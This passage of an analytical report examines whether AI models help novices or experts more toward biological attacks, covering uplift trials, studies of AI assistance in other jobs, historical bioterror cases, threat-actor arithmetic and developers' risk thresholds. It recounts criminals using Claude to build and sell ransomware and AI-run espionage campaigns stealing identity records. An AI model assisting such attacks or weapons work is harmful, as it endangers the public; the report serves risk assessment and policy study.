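Most of these trials had fewer than a dozen people in each group. The virology series is the most convincing because it has comparison groups, a detailed rubric and several models. Even in that series, biologists using Opus 4.6 had more critical failures than those using the older Opus 4.5. The Opus 4.6 group had one day less, which may explain the result. Still, the reversal shows that a difference of about one failure could easily be due to chance or trial conditions.

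Deloitte and other outside experts did much of the grading, and Anthropic has published results that reflect badly on its safety case. But Anthropic chooses the tasks, sets the thresholds, and decides how much detail to release. It has good reasons to keep the dangerous tasks secret, but without seeing them readers can't judge whether a task was too easy or whether the critical failures were really critical.

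*Review of the CB risk determination in the Claude Mythos 5.1*, a 2026 outside critique, accepts Anthropic's conclusion that the model probably cannot replace the rarest specialists. ("CB" stands for chemical and biological.) It mainly objects that the conclusion depends so heavily on the subjective judgement of perhaps fewer than ten experts. Only three assessed the chemical risk, and according to Anthropic they disagreed sharply. Two rated the model as comparable to a knowledgeable expert, while the third gave it a zero. The critique also objects that Anthropic disclosed no independent assessment of these risks. It proposes that outsiders at least see all the private data behind the decision and publish their own conclusions.

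Some features of the tests could make the models look weaker than they are. Testers used earlier versions without safeguards because the finished models would have refused too often. Anthropic suspects that Mythos 5.1's weaknesses were somewhat more pronounced in the version it tested. Participants also had at most 16 hours, while a real group could spend months.

Companies do not run human trials for every model. Anthropic relied on automated tests for Opus 5 because it judged the model no more capable than Mythos 5. Opus 5 did about as well as Mythos 5 on those tests, and sometimes slightly better. It did worse in a longer exercise that gave each model 24 hours to plan a protein-design project calling for 30 designs. Mythos 5 delivered all 30, while Opus 5 delivered 17 unranked designs in one run and none in another. Three runs are weak evidence, but they suggest that automated scores can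 be a poor guide to how useful a model is in open-ended research, which trials with people are supposed to measure.

### A crossover trial for experts

Experts are hard to study partly because they vary so much. A researcher three years past a doctorate and a professor with twenty years in virology both count as experts, and if one group happens to include more professors, their experience could be mistaken for an effect of the model. After the Active Site trial, one biosecurity writer proposed addressing this with a *crossover* design, in which each expert serves as their own comparison.

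Each person would do two different tasks of similar difficulty, one with only the internet and one with a model as well. Half would start with the internet alone and half with the model, so that practice and fatigue would not favour either condition. The researchers would average the difference between each person's two results. They would group people by degree and years of experience to see whether the gain changes with seniority. Zhang and colleagues used a similar design for their ten beginners.

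Comparing people with themselves removes most of the variation in ability, which can greatly reduce the number of experts needed. Let *ρ* be the share of the variation in scores that comes from lasting differences between people. If everyone gains about the same amount from the model, the numbers needed for equal precision are related by:

*N*(crossover) = *N*(separate groups) × (1 − *ρ*) / 2

If *ρ* is 0.8, a crossover trial with 20 experts would give as precise an estimate as a trial with 200 divided into two groups. If *ρ* is 0.5, the crossover would need 50. The crossover design reduces the number of experts needed by less if some people gain much more than others. Few organisations could recruit a hundred or more experts to randomly assign to separate groups.

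When each participant does one task with the model and another with only the internet, those who use the model first may learn something that helps them on the second task. That would improve the internet-only results and make the model's effect look smaller. Changing the order does not fully remove this problem, because people who start with the internet carry over different knowledge. The tasks would have to be different enough to limit this carryover but similar enough to compare. Half the participants should also do each task with the model and half without it, in case one task is harder.

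On routine laboratory tasks that nearly every expert completes, researchers could measure the time taken instead of the success rate. To find out whether experts gain more than novices, a trial would have to give both groups the same pairs of tasks, and it would be hard to find tasks that novices sometimes complete and experts sometimes fail.

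## Evidence from office work, medicine and cybercrime

Most of the biology trials were small. Researchers have run much bigger studies of AI help in ordinary jobs, and they can study real offenders in cybercrime. None of this work concerns biological weapons, but it shows that AI can narrow the gap between weak and strong workers in one job and widen it in another.

### Suggestions learned from the best staff

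*Generative AI at Work* (Brynjolfsson, Li and Raymond, 2025) studied 5,172 customer-support workers at a large software firm. The workers, mostly in the Philippines, answered technical questions from small American businesses by text chat. From late 2020, the firm gave some of them an assistant built on GPT-3, an early OpenAI model, which followed each chat and suggested replies. Workers with the assistant resolved 15% more problems per hour on average.

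Brynjolfsson and colleagues break this average down by skill in the 2024 draft of the paper. The least skilled fifth of workers resolved 36% more problems per hour, while the most skilled fifth showed no significant change in speed and a small drop in quality. People who had been in the job for less than a month gained the most, and those with more than a year's experience had no measurable gain. New staff with the assistant did as well after two months as staff without it did after more than six.

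Managers decided who got the assistant first, so this was not a randomised trial. The researchers compared each person's results before and after getting the assistant with those of colleagues who did not yet have it. They also checked whether weak performers had improved only because they were recovering from a bad month, and found no strong sign of it.

The assistant's design explains much of the pattern. Its developer trained it on the firm's chats, labelled by outcome, and gave extra weight to top performers' chats. Its suggestions therefore taught beginners the methods of the best staff, who had little to learn from the suggestions themselves. If the assistant had too little data on a topic, it made no suggestion. Staff adopted 38% of the suggestions on average, and those who adopted the most gained more than twice as much as those who adopted the fewest. Similarly, Zhang and colleagues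 found that novices in biology who deferred more to the models tended to score higher.

*Generative AI in Action* (2026) reports a newer experiment in Alibaba's customer service. AI suggestions shortened chats and raised customers' ratings, but they disrupted the work of the best performers. Just as many customers came back within three days, so the answers solved no more problems even though customers liked them more. An expert grading a written plan for an experiment could likewise give it a higher score even if the plan would work no better.

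The closest match in biology is routine technique with good published instructions. This fits the Active Site trial, where the largest gain was in cell culture. But few laboratories record how their best people handle every problem and whether their solutions work, so a general chatbot probably has no comparable records to learn from. It also doesn't reliably withhold an answer when it has too little information.

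### Advice that the user has to judge

Otis, Clarke and colleagues (2024), in *The Uneven Impact of Generative AI on Entrepreneurial Performance*, tested much more open-ended help. In 2023, they randomly assigned 640 small-business owners in Kenya either business guides or a WhatsApp assistant built on GPT-4. Owners could ask the assistant anything, and it answered each question with three to five suggestions. The researchers then surveyed revenues and profits four times over two months.

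On average, the assistant had no detectable effect. But the published version, *The Uneven Impact of Generative Artificial Intelligence on Entrepreneurial Performance*, reports that owners who had been doing poorly did nearly 10% worse because of the assistant, while strong performers may have gained over 15%. The evidence for a difference between the two groups is stronger than the evidence for either group's effect alone, and the researchers had preregistered their test for that difference.

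Weak and strong performers asked similar questions, got similar advice and were about equally likely to act on it, but they chose different suggestions. Weak performers were especially likely to take generic advice, such as cutting prices and spending more on advertising, which can lose money if it does not suit the business. Strong performers chose specific ideas, such as another source of power during blackouts or a new detergent for a car wash. This part of the analysis was exploratory, so the explanation is less certain than the difference it is meant to explain.

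The customer-support firm had done most of the judging before a suggestion reached a beginner, while the owners in Kenya had to do it themselves. An experiment with management consultants shows that the task matters too. Brynjolfsson and colleagues note that GPT-4 improved the consultants' work on some tasks and that the weaker consultants gained most. But on a task beyond the model's abilities, consultants who used it were 19% less likely to reach a correct solution, according to *When the Scaffold Stays On* (2026), a paper on AI and the training of elite skills.

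### When the gap narrows

A simple formula brings these results together. Suppose that a share *g* of a model's suggestions are good, that acting on a good one brings a benefit *B*, and that acting on a bad one costs *L*. If a user acts on a share *a* of the good suggestions and a share *b* of the bad ones, the average gain per suggestion is:

gain = *g* × *a* × *B* − (1 − *g*) × *b* × *L*

Experts are better at telling good suggestions from bad, which raises their gain, but they would have done many of the good things anyway, so *B* is smaller for them. For example, a hypothetical novice acts on half of all suggestions, good or bad, and a good one is worth 1 to them. A hypothetical expert acts on 90% of the good suggestions and 10% of the bad, but a good one is worth only 0.3 to them.

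| Share of suggestions that are good | Cost of acting on a bad one | Novice's gain | Expert's gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 1 | 0.40 | 0.23 |
| 40% | 1 | −0.10 | 0.05 |
| 90% | 10 | −0.05 | 0.14 |

The first row resembles the customer support results, and the second resembles the results from Kenya. The third complicates the picture for biology, because it shows that a model can be right nine times out of ten and still widen the gap between novices and experts if mistakes have serious consequences.

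However, the harm from a mistake depends on what the user had to lose. A bad price cut could reduce a Kenyan shopkeeper's income. A beginner in a laboratory would probably have failed anyway, as over 90% of the internet-only group in the Active Site trial did. Bad advice can waste the beginner's time and materials but can hardly lower the chance of success, so the losses in Kenya are a poor guide to biology. The other half of the result, that people who cannot judge advice gain little from it, more plausibly applies to biology. The formula predicts that novices will catch up as models improve and *g* rises, unless the remaining errors are the harmful ones.

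### The public as patients

In late 2024, Bean, Payne and colleagues measured how much of a model's knowledge reaches an untrained user (*Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public*). They gave 1,298 British adults descriptions of medical problems, such as a sudden severe headache, and asked them what might be wrong and what to do, with options ranging from staying at home to calling an ambulance. The researchers randomly assigned participants to use GPT-4o, Llama 3, Command R+ or whatever they would normally use at home, which for most was a search engine or their own knowledge.

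When the researchers gave the models the full descriptions, the models named at least one relevant condition 94.9% of the time. People using the same models did so less than 34.5% of the time. The control group's odds of doing so were 1.76 times as high as theirs, which implies a success rate of a little under half. The models on their own chose the right course of action in 56.3% of cases, while people did so in about 43%, with or without the models.

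A relevant condition came up in only about 69% of the conversations, partly because users left out important details. In a sample of 30 conversations, 16 began with an incomplete account of the symptoms. Users then dropped about half of the correct suggestions from their final answers. The models mentioned an average of 2.21 conditions per conversation, and 34% of these were right. Of the conditions that users finally listed, 38.7% were right, so users chose only slightly better than if they had picked at random from the model's suggestions.

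These results seem to conflict with those of Zhang and colleagues, whose novices gained a great deal. Different starting points explain part of the conflict. Most adults know something about headaches, but Zhang's novices knew almost no virology, so almost any help would have been an improvement. Zhang's novices also had hours for some tasks and questions that specialists had written. Bean and colleagues paid participants £2.25 for a short role-play, so they were not as motivated as a real patient, let alone an attacker.

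Troubleshooting a failed experiment is more like the medical task, because the beginner has to decide what to tell the model and may not know which details matter. Many Active Site participants, for example, never showed the model a photograph. Doctors address this problem by asking patients questions, and a model that did the same in a laboratory would remove some of the novice's disadvantage.

Training does not solve the problem either. Bean and colleagues cite a study in which doctors using a language model diagnosed only marginally better than doctors without one, and worse than the model alone. Brynjolfsson and colleagues cite a 2024 meta-analysis of more than 100 experiments by Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone. It found that people working with AI did worse on average than the better of the two alone, which counts against strong complementarity between people and AI.

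Bean and colleagues also replaced the human users with a language model that played the patient. These simulated patients named a relevant condition 60.7% of the time, and their scores did not predict which cases real people would find hard. A developer who relied on these simulations would have greatly overestimated how much the models helped the public.

All three models are now old. Rodriguez and colleagues found that 2026 models handle badly worded prompts better, which should reduce the first loss but not necessarily the second, in which users ignored a correct answer or chose a wrong one. Bean and colleagues were unsure whether better models would help users more or only widen the gap between what a model can do alone and what people achieve with it.

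### Experienced programmers

For a while, the best-known evidence on experts came from programming. Between February and June 2025, METR had 16 experienced programmers do 246 tasks on open-source projects they already worked on, and randomly decided for each task whether they could use AI. Tasks took 19% longer with AI (confidence interval 2% to 39%), although the programmers had expected it to make them faster.

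That result has not held up well. METR (2026) began a second trial in August 2025, with 57 programmers, newer tools and more than 800 tasks. The ten who returned from the first trial took 18% less time with AI, with a confidence interval from 38% less to 9% more. The 47 new recruits took 4% less time, and that interval also includes no effect.

METR thinks the true gain is probably larger, because many programmers no longer wanted to work without AI and some declined to take part. Between 30% and 50% of participants said they had held back tasks they did not want to do without AI, and one avoided submitting work that would take two hours with AI and twenty without. The trial therefore missed the tasks on which AI was likely to help most. METR calls its data only very weak evidence for the size of the change, but believes AI sped programmers up more in early 2026 than a year earlier.

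AI probably helps both beginners and experts by now, but METR's trials cannot show which group gains more because neither trial included beginners. *When the Scaffold Stays On* cites three field experiments at large firms in which an AI coding assistant helped developers complete more tasks, with the largest gains among less experienced developers.

The reversal suggests that an old null result for experts in biology may no longer hold. The first trial may have taken place during a brief period when the tools were good enough to use but not good enough to save skilled people time. The reversal also suggests that trials with expert biologists will become harder to run. If virologists come to rely on models as programmers have, the most enthusiastic may refuse to join an internet-only group, and the trial would then underestimate how much experts gain.

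### Offenders with and without skill

Cybercrime has the clearest cases of people using language models to do harm. In August 2025, Anthropic (2025) described a criminal with only basic coding skills who had used Claude to develop ransomware, which locks a victim's files until the victim pays. The criminal offered several versions to other criminals for $400 to $1,200. Anthropic judged that this person could not have built or repaired the core components without the model.

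The same report describes North Korean workers who could not write basic code or communicate professionally in English, but used Claude to get and keep remote jobs at large American technology companies. The regime had previously needed years to train such workers. In both cases, AI seems to have substituted almost entirely for the users' own ability, since they were selling a skill they did not have.

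State-linked spies could already break into networks, but AI lets them work faster, reach more targets and do less of the work themselves. In November 2025, Anthropic documented a suspected state-sponsored espionage campaign that used AI to carry out attacks autonomously. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026), which covers December 2025 to August 2026, reports that this method has since spread to every class of attacker the company investigated. One Russian espionage group targeted more than 20 organisations and had AI run most of its operation, while people mainly adjusted the automated workflows. The group took more than 300,000 national identity records from one government body.

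The ransomware seller gained more in relative terms, going from no product to several. AI probably added more total harm in the Russian group's case, although nobody knows how much the group would have stolen without it.

Anthropic concludes from its 2026 cases that "sophisticated attacks no longer require sophisticated attackers". The cases show that individuals and small groups can now run campaigns that once needed many skilled operators, but they are weaker evidence that people with no skill can do so. Several of the criminals were suspected affiliates of ShinyHunters, a collective already known for large data thefts, and Anthropic called the person who extorted at least 17 organisations in 2025 a "sophisticated cybercriminal". For such offenders, AI seems to have replaced colleagues more than expertise. It also did not make them careful, since one affiliate left parts of the operation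 exposed.

Anthropic can study only the people it catches using its own models, and it says it chose the most notable and novel cases over typical ones, so an incompetent user who got nowhere with Claude would be unlikely to appear. The reports also have no comparison group, so the company's estimates of uplift depend on its investigators' judgement of what each offender could have done alone. The reports are good evidence that substitution can happen outside a trial, but they don't show how often it does.

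These findings carry over to biology only in part, mainly because software is easy to test. A beginner can run a program, see that it fails, paste the error into the model and try again within minutes. The computer does the checking an expert would otherwise do. If each attempt has an independent 5% chance of working, the chance of at least one success is 92% after 50 attempts, which might take a programmer an afternoon, but only 19% after four. Successful beginners in the Active Site trial needed about four attempts for cell culture.

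A laboratory experiment can also take days to fail, without showing why. Each attempt uses up materials and has to be done by hand, whereas an AI agent can write and run code itself. The ransomware seller is therefore weak evidence that a novice could do the same in a wet lab. Cybercrime is a closer comparison for biology done on a computer, such as searching the literature or designing a protein. Software can catch some mistakes in a design, but often only an experiment can show whether the design works.

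## Who could attempt an attack, and how AI changes their number

Anthropic could study the cybercriminals it caught, but biological attackers are too rare to study that way. *Going Viral*, an article on COVID-19 and bioterrorism, notes that the Global Terrorism Database lists more than 200,000 terrorist events between 1970 and 2019, of which only 38 involved biological weapons. Estimates of how many people might attempt an attack with a model's help therefore have to rely on a few old cases and a lot of calculation.

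### Three attacks before chatbots

In 1984, members of the Rajneeshee cult in Oregon poisoned restaurant customers with bacteria. About 750 people fell ill and nobody died. The cult's members were neither eminent scientists nor complete beginners. A nurse who ran the commune's medical services took a leading part, and the commune had its own medical laboratory. The group lacked the skill for a much deadlier attack, but there is little sign that they wanted one. According to *Going Viral*, they only wanted to keep people from voting in a local election.

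In the early 1990s, Aum Shinrikyo tried repeatedly to kill large numbers of people with anthrax and botulinum toxin, and apparently harmed nobody with either. Bleek's *Revisiting Aum Shinrikyo* describes a programme with millions of dollars, its own buildings and some relevant expertise. Its head had studied agricultural and veterinary medicine before starting doctoral work in virology, and another senior member was a medical doctor. But viruses and bacteria require different skills, and the head lacked tacit knowledge of working with bacteria.

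*Aum Shinrikyo* (Danzig, Sageman and colleagues, 2012) gives the most detailed account and draws on interviews with former members. Presenting an earlier edition, Danzig said, "You need to have a hands-on feel for growing bacteria in a lab" (Global Security Newswire, *Cult Demonstrates Chemical Terrorism Threat*, 2011). With chemical weapons, he added, people with the right training can follow the recipe. Aum had members with graduate degrees in chemistry, and its sarin attacks in 1994 and 1995 killed 20 people. Its biological weapons programme failed, although it had the same money and leaders.

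A chatbot might have told the virologist what he did not know about bacteria, but the cult might not have used the information. It released one of its biological products even though the product had had no effect on test animals. Global Security Newswire also describes leaders who exaggerated their progress to please the cult's founder. Bleek thinks that if the cult had overcome one obstacle, others would probably have stopped it.

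The anthrax letters of 2001 killed five people in the United States. *Addressing the Misuse Potential of Life Science Research* reports that Swiss life scientists, when asked about misuse of their field, pointed to the letters as the only large-scale case so far. In 2010, the US Justice Department concluded that Bruce Ivins, an anthrax researcher at the army's main biodefence laboratory, had sent the letters and had acted alone. He had died in 2008, before prosecutors charged him, so no court tested the evidence. In 2011, a National Academy of Sciences panel found that the scientific evidence alone could not establish where the spores came from.

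If the Justice Department was right about who sent the 2001 anthrax letters, the attacker had expertise, materials and a laboratory, and mainly lacked the wish to kill many people. *Going Viral* argues that the letters were at least partly meant to exploit people's fear of disease. If the department was wrong, nobody knows what training the attacker had, so the best-known example of an expert attacker may not have been an expert.

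None of the three cases clearly involved a pure novice. Aum's virologist would count as partly trained, because his expertise was in a neighbouring field. But beginners who read for a fortnight and give up do not appear in histories of terrorism, so the known cases probably exaggerate how well trained would-be attackers are.

### Adding up the groups

The *threat-actor pool* is the set of people who have both the wish and the ability to attempt an attack. To estimate how many successful attacks it might produce, we can divide the population into groups by training and add up the results:

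expected successes = Σ (*N* × *w* × *t* × *s*)

For each group, *N* is the number of people, *w* is the share who wish to attack, *t* is the share of those wishing to attack who try, and *s* is the chance that an attempt succeeds. Σ adds up the results for all groups. The formula counts every success equally, though an expert's attack might do more harm than a novice's.

Uplift trials measure something like the change in *s*. But a model could also raise *t*, because people are more likely to try something they expect to work. Righetti (2025), in *Dual-Use AI Capabilities and the Risk of Bioterrorism*, compares two people: one who thinks a weapon would take a year and have a 1% chance of working, and one who thinks it would take three months and have a 20% chance. The second person seems much more likely to start.

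### Amateurs, scientists and governments

Sandberg and Nelson (2020), in *Who Should We Fear More*, asked whether many weak actors or a few powerful ones pose the greater danger. They modelled an attack as a chain of steps, all of which an actor has to complete. They assumed that the steps are independent and that an actor's chance of completing each one rises with power along an S-shaped curve, which is near zero for weak actors, climbs steeply in the middle, and is near one for strong actors. They also assumed that power follows a *power law*, a distribution in which weak actors vastly outnumber strong ones.

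Under these assumptions, an attack would probably come from a powerful actor, even though weak actors are far more numerous. This is because weak actors' small disadvantages at each step multiply over a long series of steps. With fewer steps, weak actors can quickly become the more likely source. If the steps differ in difficulty, the hardest one does the most to limit who succeeds.

The number of steps in an attack can change the answer, as an invented example shows. Suppose that a million amateurs, 10,000 disaffected scientists and 50 governments all try, and that their chances of success at each step are 30%, 60% and 95% respectively.

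| Steps in the chain | Successful amateurs | Successful scientists | Successful governments |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 2,430 | 778 | 39 |
| 10 | 6 | 60 | 30 |
| 15 | 0.01 | 5 | 23 |

If the number of people in each group stays the same, amateurs account for most successes when an attack takes five steps, scientists when it takes ten, and governments when it takes fifteen.

*Who Should We Fear More* presents a theoretical model, and its conclusion depends on the curves it assumes. Its abstract doesn't mention language models, but the paper suggests a useful distinction between the ways they could help attackers. A language model that slightly improves everyone's chances at each step may leave powerful actors ahead. One that does whole steps for the user leaves fewer steps to complete, which favours weaker actors. One that can't help with the hardest step may not change much for anyone.

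Montague (2023), in *Towards a Grand Unified Threat Model of Biotechnology*, argues that the hardest step in designing a new organism to cause a global catastrophe is finding out how it would spread in the real world. He estimates that this is tens of thousands to tens of millions of times harder than earlier steps. Spread depends mostly on the environment, so nobody could calculate it from the design, and AI would not help because the necessary data do not exist. He concludes that only well-resourced groups that set out to do harm could succeed.

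Montague presents this as a reply to Sandberg and Nelson, who he says found that amateurs and students pose most of the danger. In their abstract, Sandberg and Nelson report that result only for short chains, and otherwise come close to Montague's view. His argument applies to new organisms with global effects, so it is much less relevant to smaller attacks such as the one in Oregon.

### The 49-to-1 threshold

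In the earlier ten-step example, access to the model raised the novice's chance of completing the plan by 0.51 percentage points and the expert's by 25. Giving the model to novices therefore adds more expected successes than giving it to experts only if novices who try outnumber experts who try by more than about 49 to 1 (25 divided by 0.51).

This threshold is very sensitive to the inputs:

| Assumptions | Novice's gain (points) | Expert's gain (points) | Novices needed per expert |
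|---|---|---|---|
| Original example | 0.51 | 25 | 49 |
| Model raises the novice to 55% per step, not 60% | 0.16 | 25 | 161 |
| Model raises the novice to 70% per step | 2.7 | 25 | 9 |
| Plan has 5 steps | 4.7 | 18 | 4 |
| Plan has 20 steps | 0.0036 | 24 | 6,650 |
| Model does 7 of the 10 steps perfectly and gives no help with the others | 12 | 38 | 3 |

The threshold depends heavily on the length of the plan, and there is no agreed way to count the steps in a real one. It also depends on the model's quality. If a better model raises the novice's chance of success at each step from 60% to 70%, the threshold falls from 49 to 9. This supports the view that novices will matter more as models improve, at least if models help with every step. If one step remains very hard for novices, the threshold could stay high however good the advice on the other nine becomes.

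### How many would try

To use the threshold, we would need the ratio of novices to experts among people who attempt an attack, not in the population. Nobody has measured this ratio, but Righetti estimates the numbers needed to calculate it as part of a model of lone attackers, or very small groups, who try to start an epidemic. He counts people who could afford an attempt and guesses how often people of each kind would devote at least a month to one. He applies these rates only to people capable of succeeding. The last column shows how many attempts the rates would imply if they held for everyone in each group.

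| Group | People worldwide | Attempts per million people per year | Attempts per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Biology PhDs with wet-lab skills | 150,000 | 0.3 | 0.045 |
| People with a bachelor's degree in science, technology, engineering or mathematics (STEM) | 20 million | 0.03 | 0.6 |
| Others | 200 million | 0.01 | 2 |

People in the last group outnumber the PhDs by about 1,300 to 1. But Righetti assumes that a PhD is 30 times as likely to try, partly because specialists are more aware of the option and more likely to succeed. Among people who try, the ratio is then about 44 to 1, just below the threshold of 49 above which novices would add more successes than experts. If PhDs were only ten times as likely to try, the ratio would be 133 to 1 and novices would add more, but if they were a hundred times as likely, it would be 13 to 1 and experts would add more. There isn't enough evidence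 to tell which of these assumptions is right.

Righetti cites a database with 13 cases of people pursuing biological agents between 1993 and 2024, about half of whom seem to have had a STEM degree. On their face, these cases suggest that people with a scientific education are greatly overrepresented among those who try, though the sample is very small and public records miss many attempts. Official figures for ricin, a plant toxin, imply about one incident every three years in the United States, but some specialists told Righetti that the true number of people who intend to use it is more than 30 times higher. If records miss novices more often than experts, the true ratio of novices to experts could be much higher than the recorded one.

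The number of experts depends on how they are defined. American universities award nearly 10,000 doctorates in biological and biomedical sciences a year, according to Transformer. Righetti counts only about 2,600 new American PhDs a year as having the relevant wet-lab experience. The broader definition makes the group almost four times as large, though less skilled on average.

### Why attacks are rare

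In 2026, Amodei argued that people who want to kill on a huge scale rarely know how. In a passage that Transformer quotes, he worries that there may be many malicious but otherwise average people, and that if killing millions became easy, "sooner or later one of them will do it". *How I think about catastrophic biological risk part II* also argues that bioterrorism is rare mainly because of technical limits, and that many people and groups would be motivated to cause a catastrophe if they could.

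Some people have wanted to cause mass death. *Going Viral* describes RISE, a group in 1970s Chicago that sought biological weapons to kill most of humanity and repopulate the Earth with environmentalists. Most terrorists have narrower goals, and a contagious disease might kill their own supporters. But even if only a very small share of a very large population wants mass death, that can still be many people.

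Steph Batalis of Georgetown University draws the opposite lesson from the number of biology PhDs. She told Transformer that people who have the skills do not necessarily want to use a bioweapon. That is true, but it is little evidence about everyone else. Suppose that one person in a million would carry out a mass attack if able to. We would then expect 0.15 such people among Righetti's 150,000 experts, so most likely none, and 200 among his 200 million others. The good record of experts is therefore about what we would expect whether or not Amodei is right.

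The record of people with less training is a better reason for doubt. At the same one-in-a-million rate, the 20 million STEM graduates would include about 20 willing attackers. They could read much of the relevant literature, as OpenAI's trial found, yet *Going Viral* reports no successful mass-casualty attack by any terrorist using a contagious agent. Either fewer people want to attack than that rate implies, or something other than a lack of public information stops them. Many people who want to kill may also prefer a gun, which is easier to get and more certain to work.

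Past predictions also give reason for caution. In a 2005 survey that Righetti cites, experts put the chance of a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear attack within five years at 50%. *A review of the question of WMD terrorism* (2019) recounts how public figures predicted after the Aum attacks that terrorists would cause mass casualties with such weapons within five or ten years. Concern later turned to amateur biologists. *Synthetic Biology and Biosecurity* quotes a 2008 article that imagined practically anyone of average intelligence creating new organisms in a garage, and treats this kind of claim as a myth. These warnings tended to confuse access to tools with the ability to use them. Chatbots might be different because they offer some of the missing ability, but people also made confident claims about the earlier technologies.

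Materials also limit the number of attackers. Righetti excludes people who could not afford the equipment. Aum Shinrikyo had millions, and its case shows that money does not guarantee success.

Persistence may matter just as much. Righetti looked at terrorist plots, surveyed forecasters and checked his estimates against data on dieting and gym membership. He estimates that 32% of those who put in a month of effort would continue for three months, 16% for six and 8% for a year. The median forecaster in his survey gave a STEM graduate a 0.8% chance of making a virus after three months of work, 3.5% after six months and 7% after a year. Most of the expected successes therefore come from the few who persist for at least a year. Aum was unusual in that it kept returning to biological weapons despite repeated failures.

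These figures make saving time more important. A model might double a graduate's speed, so that six months of work takes three, without letting anyone do something they could never have done alone. On Righetti's estimates, this would raise the overall success rate from about 1% to nearly 2%, because more people would succeed before they gave up. This effect would not show up in a trial that gives everyone plenty of time or pays people to keep attending.

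### People who are one or two gaps short

Comparisons of novices and experts leave out the people who may be closest to gaining a new ability. Someone might have a 90% chance at eight of the ten steps but only 30% at the other two, perhaps because they require techniques from another field. Without a model, this person would complete the plan 3.9% of the time. If a model raised the two weak steps to 80%, the chance would become 27.5%, a gain of nearly 24 points and almost as much as the expert gained in the earlier example. Raising the novice from 50% to 80% on two steps would add only about 0.15 points, because most attempts would still fail on the other eight.

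There are also many more partly trained people than experts. Their number is uncertain because Righetti's 20 million STEM graduates include engineers and mathematicians who may never have studied biology. He estimates that about 435,000 Americans earn a STEM bachelor's degree each year, and the 131,500 biology degrees that Jia and colleagues cite are about 30% of that. If the same proportion held worldwide, about six million of the 20 million would have a biology degree, 40 times his estimate of the number of PhDs.

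With these counts, the invented gains and Righetti's attempt rates, biology graduates would add about four times as many expected successes as either experts or novices if all six million were two gaps short, but less than half as many as either if only one in ten were. Their importance therefore depends on how many have just a few gaps, which nobody has measured either. The Active Site participants' low scores for laboratory experience suggest that a biology degree may involve very little laboratory work.

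This group also has the largest role in Righetti's scenario, in which AI raises the share of STEM graduates who could make a fairly complex known virus by ten percentage points and also helps people plan an attack. He estimates that the annual chance of an epidemic caused by a lone attacker would rise from 0.15% to about 1% if nobody took further precautions. His 90% interval for the 1% figure runs from 0.15% to about 13%. A panel of six subject experts and five superforecasters gave median estimates of 0.1% and 0.6%.

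In his rounded estimates, PhDs account for about 70% of the present risk and STEM graduates for 23%. In the AI scenario, the PhDs' share falls to 18% and the graduates' share rises to 63%. Part of this shift comes from his assumption that graduates would try twice as often if they had better prospects, but without it their share would still be about 54%. The scenario assumes the ten-point gain, so the calculation shows what such a gain would mean but doesn't test whether models provide it.

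The Active Site trial is the closest test so far, and it did not find a gain close to ten points from mid-2025 models. But it was shorter than the three months Righetti specifies, and it recruited only beginners at laboratory work, which excluded the people most likely to have only one or two gaps in their skills or knowledge.

Other trials miss partly trained people for similar reasons. Amazon wanted novices for its biological trial, and Anthropic recruited people with doctorates for its virology series. OpenAI's student cohort did consist largely of partly trained people, but only by accident, and refusals made their results harder to interpret.

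Partly trained people are also hard to study as a single group. A chemist who has never grown cells and a biology graduate who cannot analyse a DNA sequence are both partly trained, but they need different help. If a trial gives both the same task, averaging their results may hide a large gain for one of them. Researchers could instead test each recruit on every part of a harmless task, then randomly assign people with similar gaps to use either a model or the internet alone. That would require many more recruits than a trial of beginners, who can all start from roughly the same point.

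## Whether help to experts matters more for severity

The calculations so far give every successful attack equal weight. If an expert's attack would kill far more people than a novice's, a model that slightly raised experts' chances of success could add more expected deaths than one that greatly raised novices' chances. AI might also raise the *severity ceiling*, the worst harm a given kind of attacker could cause.

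### Access and ceiling

In *Artificial intelligence and biological misuse* (2023), Jonas Sandbrink, a biosecurity researcher at Oxford, argued that language models mainly widen access to capabilities that already exist, while *biological design tools* mainly raise the maximum possible harm. These tools are AI systems trained on biological data that help scientists design proteins or other biological agents.

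| | Without language models | With language models |
|---|---|---|
| Without design tools | Few people can cause large-scale harm | More people can use existing capabilities |
| With design tools | Skilled people can cause worse harm | More people can cause worse harm |

Sandbrink's argument about the ceiling starts from a hypothesis that evolution imposes a trade-off on natural pathogens between how easily they spread and how badly they harm their hosts. Design tools might one day overcome it. He thought such an attack unlikely, because few people would want to carry one out and the design would still take a lot of skill, time and money. But he also worried about governments. The United States left the biological weapons it developed in the 1960s out of its war plans, partly because they might harm friendly troops, and it might have been tempted by more predictable weapons. He described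 most of these risks as speculative, and the design tools of 2023 could only make proteins with fairly simple, single functions.

The tools have since multiplied. Chan and colleagues cite a count of 1,107 AI-enabled biological tools in 76 countries, with almost as many released in 2023 and 2024 as in the previous four years combined. Hindustan Times' *Silicon meets DNA* reports that researchers at Stanford University and the Arc Institute used AI to write complete working genomes, 16 of which became viruses that kill bacteria. This is an advance in design, though such viruses do not infect people.

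Until recently, people needed training to use a design tool, so the tools mostly increased the maximum harm that experts could do. AI agents narrow this gap between experts and novices because they can run the tools for the user. Richard Moulange of the Centre for Long-Term Resilience, a British think tank, told Transformer that he expects people to send biological questions to agents, which will run a set of specialised tools and explain the results in ordinary language. Sandbrink had also predicted this, and added that language models might eventually become better at design than the specialised tools. The agents that RAND tested in 2026 could often run such tools but made mistakes that someone had to catch, so expertise probably still helps for now.

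### What the developers' thresholds assume

AI companies have built a similar division into their safety rules. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) has two levels for biology and chemistry. A model reaches High if it gives meaningful help that enables "novice" actors (anyone with a basic relevant technical background) to create "known biological or chemical threats". It reaches Critical if it can "enable an expert to develop a highly dangerous novel threat vector", or if it can complete the whole process of making a threat without human intervention when connected to equipment.

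OpenAI associates High with more frequent attacks by non-state groups, and Critical with a new agent that could kill millions. OpenAI must have strong safeguards before it releases a High model. If a model reaches Critical, the company must halt further development until it has specified adequate safeguards.

Anthropic also has two thresholds. According to *CB Threat Models*, a summary of the company's policy, a model reaches CB-1 if it can "significantly help individuals or groups with basic technical backgrounds", such as an undergraduate STEM degree, to make and use known weapons with catastrophic potential. CB-2 concerns novel weapons. ConductAtlas' *RSP v3.3 CB-2 Threshold Clarification* records that this threshold used to cover models that could help "moderately resourced expert-backed teams". Since May 2026, it has covered only models that could stand in for world-leading specialists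 throughout the development of a novel weapon.

| Threshold | User it assumes | Weapon |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI High | Person with basic relevant training | Known |
| OpenAI Critical, first route | Expert | Novel |
| OpenAI Critical, second route | None, because the model works alone | Known or novel |
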